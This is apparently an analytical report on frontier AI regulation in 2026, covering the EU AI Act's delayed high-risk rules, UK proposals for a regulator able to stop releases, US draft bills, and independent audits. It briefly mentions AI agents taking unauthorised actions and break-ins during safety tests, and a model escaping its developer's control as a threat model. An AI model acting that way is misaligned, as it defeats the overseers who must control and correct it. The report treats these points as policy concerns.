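The rules for high-risk uses depended on harmonised standards that did not exist. These standards are meant to specify what a company can't easily tell from a legal text, such as how much testing makes a CV-ranking tool reliable enough. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the rules. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for delivering them.

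Many governments were also late in choosing national authorities and the bodies that check products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the delay that November, cited this slow progress along with missing standards and guidance. Applying the rules on time would have made companies pay for compliance before anyone could reliably tell them what it required.

Businesses had also lobbied for a pause, and European leaders worried about falling behind the United States. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pressed to exempt regulated industrial products from the Act altogether, with support from France and Italy. Talks failed over this issue in late April, and negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May.

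The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave Merz part of what he wanted by moving machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules to the EU's machinery safety law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Late standards justify a later start, but they don't explain why machinery needed a different law, so industry pressure affected the result.

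| | Most capable models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| Practical guidance | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Standards, still unfinished in May 2026 |
| Original start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | August 2026 for standalone systems, August 2027 for AI in products |
| Start after the Omnibus | Unchanged | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

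The rules for capable models had few of these problems. They were already in force, one office supervised them, and the Code had given companies usable guidance. They also applied to only a few developers, most of them American, so European manufacturers had less reason to fight them. By the May deal, Claude Mythos Preview had made frontier models look more dangerous, so a delay would have been harder to defend.

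### A correction or a retreat

Supporters of the delay call it a repair. The EU's lawmakers wrote that the missing standards and authorities would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the old date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by the information site euaiact.com, similarly argues that the EU delayed one part of the Act, expanded another and rolled back nothing already in force. The expansion, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

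The Omnibus also weakened a rule already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Under the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support that understanding. The change is small, and the old duty was vague.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. More than 100 civil society groups had criticized the wider package of digital changes in similar terms when the Commission proposed it. Job and loan applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, though discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

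The delay may also last longer than it appears to, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, which limits the problem, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid redesigns that might make an old tool fairer.

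The Commission had proposed that the rules begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council replaced this trigger with fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They chose the latest dates in the Commission's plan, so the rules can't start earlier even if the standards are finished early. In return, companies got certainty, which is valuable after a deadline that moved at the last minute.

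The postponement was reasonable because the original timetable was unworkable, but the late standards do not justify such a broad exemption for existing products. Lawmakers could have kept the delay and still required products launched during it to comply within a year or two of the new start date.

### What early rules cost Europe

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides the best evidence that an early digital rule can suppress useful products. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the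 long run.

The fall in launches matters more than the exits, because many abandoned apps have few users. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so halving launches also removes some apps that would have succeeded. But the researchers mainly compared the store before and after the law, and other changes in those years could explain part of the drop. Their estimate of consumer benefit also leaves out the value of privacy.

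That value is real, though hard to measure in euros. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites, and compares sites covered by the GDPR with sites that were not. The law reduced the number of consumers the company could observe by 12.5%. A substantial minority of people evidently did not want to be tracked and used the choice the law gave them.

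Europeans have also waited longer for some AI products.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

None of these delays resulted mainly from the AI Act. Bard and Meta AI reached Europe before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The delays are still a drawback of European digital regulation, and anyone predicting the next rule's effects should count them. But repealing the AI Act would not have brought Apple's features to European iPhones sooner. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of an American order.

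Estimates of the Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000–7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or about 5–9% of the system's price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's supporting study objected that this figure applied the cost of high-risk rules to all AI spending and assumed that companies had no existing quality controls.

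The Commission expected more modest savings from the whole Omnibus package, between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, or less than €1 for each EU resident. This estimate covers paperwork and other administrative costs, so it leaves out losses from products that companies never launched. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, arguing that there were no meaningful alternatives to compare. That argument is hard to accept, since the Commission could at least have compared a 16-month delay with a shorter one.

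Europe's lag in frontier AI has other causes that are easier to document. Mario Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission, found that the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a serious handicap for data centre operators. The EU has more people than the United States, but European startups must deal with many languages and national rules. Draghi also blamed heavy regulation, so his report doesn't rule out the AI Act as a cause.

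The Act probably did not cause Europe's lag in frontier models, because American companies already led when ChatGPT appeared, nearly two years before the Act took effect. But it could make it harder for Europe to catch up, especially for small companies that build hiring or medical tools. In October 2025 the Commission reported that only 13.5% of European businesses used AI, according to Pinsent Masons. If uncertainty about the rules keeps that share low, the lost productivity could be much larger than the cost of compliance.

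Nobody can yet compare these costs with measured safety gains, because the high-risk rules haven't started and the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months. Researchers could use the delay to measure how often hiring and lending systems make unfair decisions now, and again after December 2027. Without that baseline, both sides will still be relying on evidence from the GDPR in 2030.

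### Building correction into a law

EU lawmakers expected to make mistakes in the Act and gave later officials several ways to fix them. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also report on the AI Office's powers by August 2028, on the whole Act by August 2029, and on enforcement by 2031.

The first yearly review appeared in May 2026, and most governments consulted saw no reason to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses. They pointed out that the high-risk rules had not begun and that nobody could yet enforce the bans. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing laws covered the danger but marked the idea for further monitoring. Reviews would have more evidence to examine, and so be more useful, if the law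 started them after a set period of enforcement or a serious incident instead of on a date chosen years earlier.

Delegated powers let the Commission update details of the law without new legislation, whereas California's officials can only recommend such changes. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, add other measures of capability, or add uses to the high-risk list within the eight existing areas. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extendable to six, and can revoke the power at any time.

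The Commission may not use this power. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, although developers had long been improving models in ways that training compute measures poorly. Officials can partly make up for this by designating individual dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Flexible rules can also be weakened under pressure. For high-risk uses, the Act guards against this by letting the Commission remove a use from the list only if overall protection doesn't fall.

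A code is easier to revise than a statute because its drafters can change the recommended tests while the legal duty stays the same. Lawmakers made revision easier in the Omnibus by removing the Commission's power to give codes formal legal approval. They explained that codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of compliance. Companies can still rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties. The drawback of a code is that a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and regulators then have to judge that company's methods individually.

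The high-risk rules needed this flexibility in their start date but lacked it. In 2024 the Act set a fixed date for duties that depended on unfinished standards, and only another law could change it. In the original Act, lawmakers could have tied the start date to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline in case they were never finished, as the Commission later proposed. They could also have approved a temporary code for high-risk uses, as they did for general-purpose models, so that slow standards bodies could not delay the whole system.

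Lawmakers can change the statute itself quickly when they agree. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. A ban on systems that make such images required an amendment to the Act, and took effect eleven months after the investigation opened. But lawmakers could add the ban to a bill they were already negotiating, and few people were willing to defend the practice. A change that frontier developers or European manufacturers strongly opposed would probably take longer, so the details most likely to become outdated belong in the parts of a law that officials can revise without renegotiating the rest.

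## Who should be able to stop a release

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market. The British government has no such power, although it runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models. On 18 November 2026 a cross-party committee of eleven MPs proposed a law that would let a regulator delay, ban or suspend a model. Several competing proposals for such a power were already circulating in Washington.

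### What Britain can do now

AISI tests models before and after release, but only if their developers agree. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 another committee of MPs found some developers had not given the institute early access, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023. Access has since improved, but it doesn't give AISI a say in the launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 while AISI was still testing it.

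MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with the public testers about safety.

Three other British regulators, which cover communications, data protection and equality, have no power to refuse approval for a new AI product, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the party had not introduced a bill by October 2026.

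The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four safeguards on 30 November: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. He also offered companies AISI's help with evaluating their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but companies are free to decline it.

### The ten gaps

Developers told MPs on a House of Commons select committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But companies use different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the committee's proposed remedies. The MPs want these included in a bill in the next parliamentary session.

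| Purpose | Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding acceptable risk | No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits, using technical evidence from AISI |
| Seeing inside companies | No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| | No independent check of safety claims | A new regulator can require one |
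| | No duty to report incidents and near misses | Mandatory reporting |
| | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for warnings |
| Acting before harm | Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| | No required safety evidence before release | Developers substantiate their claims, with a new assessment after any material change |
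| | No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or ban deployment, or suspend a service |
| | Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | The same checks before release, plus cooperation with other G20 countries |
| Redress afterwards | Unclear liability and routes to compensation | Clear responsibility across the supply chain, routes to redress, and criminal offences for harmful misuse |

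The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society accepts, AISI to supply evidence, and the regulator to enforce the limits. Developers may show AISI more if it is separate from the regulator and can't punish them. Separation would also let the regulator examine AISI, whose tests led to 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in July. But Britain would have to recruit for both bodies from the same small group of experts.

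The power to pause training and testing goes further than most proposals. It fits the events of 2026, because all the break-ins happened during tests, over which a regulator that could act only at release would have had no authority. But most of those tests took place at American companies, so a British regulator could not have stopped them.

Ministers would probably find the first gap hardest to close. A limit such as "no serious increase in the risk of cyberattacks" leaves the decision to whoever interprets "serious". A useful limit has to refer to something testers can measure, and ministers would need to revise it as the tests improve.

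### Liability and whistleblowers

Liability can address harms that a regulator missed, but it works poorly for the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Liability also needs a standard of conduct. US senators have debated a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as reasonable. If Congress leaves that to the courts, companies may not know what the standard requires until years after a disaster.

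An employee's warning can arrive much earlier. Former employees told the British committee about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons not to speak up. A confidential channel would do little to help an employee who could lose valuable shares by using it, so Parliament would also have to make contract terms that allow this unenforceable. Warnings also need to reach somebody with the power to act, which is another reason to create the regulator at the same time.

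### Four designs for a stopping power

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for testing voluntarily at first. TechCentral reports that once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Startups and academic systems would be exempt.

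Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. The framework Anthropic published that month would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

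Anthropic then drafted a bill that gives officials less freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. The judge could halt a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

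*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that circulated in Washington in November, borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and federal examiners would work inside the leading companies.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency | Anthropic's draft bill | Hazard levels |
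|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board with a majority of independent experts, under US government oversight | A federal agency | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Federal agencies set the levels, and examiners check the safeguards |
| Evidence | The body's tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities | Mandatory safety evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Examiners' tests, with full access to models and facilities |
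| Speed | Review up to 30 days before release | No deadline described | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing | Continuous review, with the scale due within six months |
| Appeal | None described | None described | Through the federal courts | None described |
| Who pays | Developers | Not stated | Developers may pay the evaluators | Not stated |

The institutions that these designs copy offer models for some of the details the designs leave out. A stockbroker can appeal a FINRA penalty within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has two days to dispute that there is an emergency, and a separate board must rule within five days. Regulated companies pay fees that fund most American nuclear inspections and much bank supervision.

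The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### A worrying test two weeks before launch

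Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March its testers report that the model took over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts, while the best public model succeeded in one of ten. The figures are invented, but the uncertainty is typical. If the two models were equally capable, the new one would still get at least four of the five total successes about 15% of the time. Forty more attempts with each model would probably show whether the gap is real, but not whether the new model could beat a network with active defenders.

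Hassabis's testing body could have had the model for about two weeks by then and could run the extra attempts itself. While the scheme was voluntary, the company could launch on 15 March whatever the body found, but once passing became mandatory, an unclear result would probably delay the launch.

Amodei's agency could also hold the model back. If the agency followed aviation practice, the company would have to satisfy it before launching, so the doubt would count against release. Without a deadline for the agency's decision, the company might wait days or most of a year.

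Under Anthropic's draft bill, the model would almost certainly launch on time. Four successes against an undefended simulation don't establish an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. If an outside evaluator disagreed and completed its assessment on 8 March, it would have until 11 March to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have four days to prepare a case and persuade a judge. The evaluators' reviews are also only periodic, so one might not be under way in March.

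Examiners inside the company could see the result on the day it appeared. If the result moved the model up a hazard level, the company would need stronger safeguards. But the November framework gives examiners no explicit power to delay a launch, and it describes penalties for ignoring warning signs only in its section on defence. The British regulator would have a clear power to delay the model's release, though only in Britain.

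Whether a model can be released depends heavily on who has to prove what. Anthropic's bill requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous, which protects companies from hasty or hostile officials but allows a release when the evidence is unclear. Under an approval system, the company must show that its model is safe enough, so unclear evidence keeps the model off the market.

For a hosted model, a sensible compromise would let officials order one pause of perhaps two weeks on credible evidence, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Two weeks is enough for the extra attempts, and the results would give the judge better evidence. Officials should not be able to renew the pause without new evidence. Open-weight models need a longer review because a mistaken release can't be undone.

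### How an independent audit would work

Officials would need evidence they could trust, and much of it is inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors could check it. They would interview staff and examine non-public material, such as the model's internals, training processes, and records of computing use and safety decisions. They would check whether the company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards.

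The company could correct factual errors in the report but should have no undue influence over its conclusions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

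Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| 2 | More access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
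| 3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a good audit today can't rule out that the company hid something important. But it can make deception harder, since a false account has to match training records, test logs and what several employees remember.

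An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. The researchers want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews. Without these reviews, an annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, could miss several models that a company trained and released between visits.

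An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Anthropic's draft bill bars payments tied to the result, but an auditor could still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a public "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fixed fee.

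Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they could benefit from it. The proposal's independence rules would also bind their employers.

In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed requiring auditors to verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would give auditors some control over the timing of a launch. Because a company with a date to meet would press for a quick answer, the auditor's independence would be even more important.

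### What surveyed experts favour

Specialists have supported outside checks before release for years. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should use outside audits, assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break their models' safeguards.

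On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements. This shows broad support, but it does little to help a government with a limited budget choose what to do first.

In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge how well 27 measures would reduce several kinds of large-scale risk, and to choose the combination they preferred. Three measures stood out: incident reports with sharing of security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of experts rated each of the three as effective in every risk area studied, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination.

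Both surveys record opinions because there were few results to measure. The researchers chose whom to invite, and people who study AI risk are more likely than most to favour action against it. The surveys also predate the 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5, the first time experts saw a government shut down a frontier model. The surveys support gathering better evidence before a release, but they don't show whether a judge, an agency or an industry body should decide what to do with that evidence.

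### What drug approval teaches about delay

A regulator can let a harmful product through or keep a useful one from people who need it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval and repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Only a small number were American, and most of those were affected because the company had already given samples to doctors.

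The law then let a company start selling a drug after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. Two years later Congress required the agency's approval before any sale. Anyone designing a 30-day review for AI likewise has to decide whether a company can release its model on day 31 if the testers haven't finished.

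Caution also harms people, but they are harder to identify, because nobody can name the patient whom a delayed drug would have saved. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Approvals became much faster. Economists led by Tomas Philipson later estimated that faster approval saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

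FDA review deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the data. Paying for more reviewers is therefore a better way to shorten a review than simply setting an earlier deadline. If a deadline is necessary, the regulator should be able to extend it once, giving its reasons.

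The comparison with drugs has limits. The FDA usually aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, by which time a leading developer may have trained several newer models. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps hackers harms people who never used it. Those people can't weigh the benefits against the risk for themselves, which is a reason to be stricter with AI than with drugs, at least for the abilities that threaten them.

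Some critics of strict standards would rely on guidance instead. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes Cantwell's choice of NIST, the federal standards agency, to write the rules, because its guidance is usually voluntary and changes often. Frequent revision would help with models that change every few months. But even a NIST standard is no longer voluntary if an auditor has to confirm that a developer meets it before release.

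### Capture, expertise and the Boeing 737 MAX

Large companies may also gain too much influence over whoever regulates them. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called this risk "real and growing", according to the Society for Computers and Law. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich developers can afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals, and that OpenAI supports mandatory rules. Exempting startups, as Hassabis suggests, would reduce this disadvantage but not the influence of the remaining companies, which would also fund the standards body he proposes.

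Aviation shows how dependence on a company can weaken even a regulator with strong powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the aircraft's new flight-control system. In October 2018 that system contributed to a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

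China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later. The US ban lasted 20 months. After the first crash, the FAA already had the legal power to act and its own estimate of the danger. It still needed staff who could question Boeing's account and a rule about how much risk required a grounding.

AI regulators would start with less expertise than the FAA had. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects to OpenAI's plan for federal oversight partly because the evaluation methods and certified assessors it depends on don't exist yet. Regulators' ability to build expertise depends partly on their budgets and the salaries they can offer. Britain's equality commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair told MPs amounted to a 35% cut. The Great American AI Act, a separate draft bill in the House, would give the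 Commerce Department's AI testers $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from developers and auditors. The bill would also let the department's testing body pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

That sum is small compared with the cost of training frontier models, but testing costs less than training. A new regulator could start with the few developers whose models could do the most damage, and use AISI's methods while it recruited staff.

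### Protecting the power from political abuse

The government's order against Fable 5 in June showed that an official could stop a model without explaining the danger. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in a public register, but it negotiated the end of this one in private. That left other developers with no guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. The council wants Congress to write a process into law because a later president can easily undo an executive measure.

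Secrecy has continued under the voluntary testing framework that followed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, so outsiders can't tell whether officials treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals.

Of the four designs, Anthropic's bill has the strongest protection against this, because a judge who doesn't answer to the president would have to see the evidence. It would also stop other agencies from suspending a model on their own authority. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after what happened in June, but the clause would protect every other developer too.

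Hassabis's plan would make a sudden order less likely by testing a model under a published protocol before launch. But it would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so an administration that disagreed with the test results could ignore the standards body. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that a voluntary scheme would bind companies. According to TechCentral, he has noted that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

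The British committee would let people challenge decisions and thinks they are entitled to know who set a limit and on what evidence. A regulator could publish a short, dated explanation of every order with little effort. Officials could withhold the details of a dangerous technique and show them to a judge in private.

### Developers abroad

A national regulator can refuse a foreign company access to its market. This works best against hosted models, especially in a large market such as the United States. A developer that faced a long British review might launch in Britain later, as several companies have done in the EU. British users would lose the model's benefits for a while, and an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a British hospital.

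Even a ban in a large market has limited effect on open-weight models. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's legal reach, and the committee is particularly worried about cheap Chinese open models that British businesses may build into their systems. A regulator could forbid British cloud companies to host such a model and tell public bodies not to buy products based on it, but it could not stop people from downloading a copy.

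Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but he has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. Those developers may have little reason to comply. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that wide access makes AI safer than technological barriers do.

The committee proposes an international agreement. It wants ministers to publish, within three months, objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency that include cooperation on access to models and on high-risk releases. Burnham hopes leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. The G20 includes China, so it is a better place for such talks than a meeting of Western allies. Cantwell has suggested a more modest step, a secure line between Washington and Beijing for warnings about serious AI incidents, which would need no agreement on safety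 standards.
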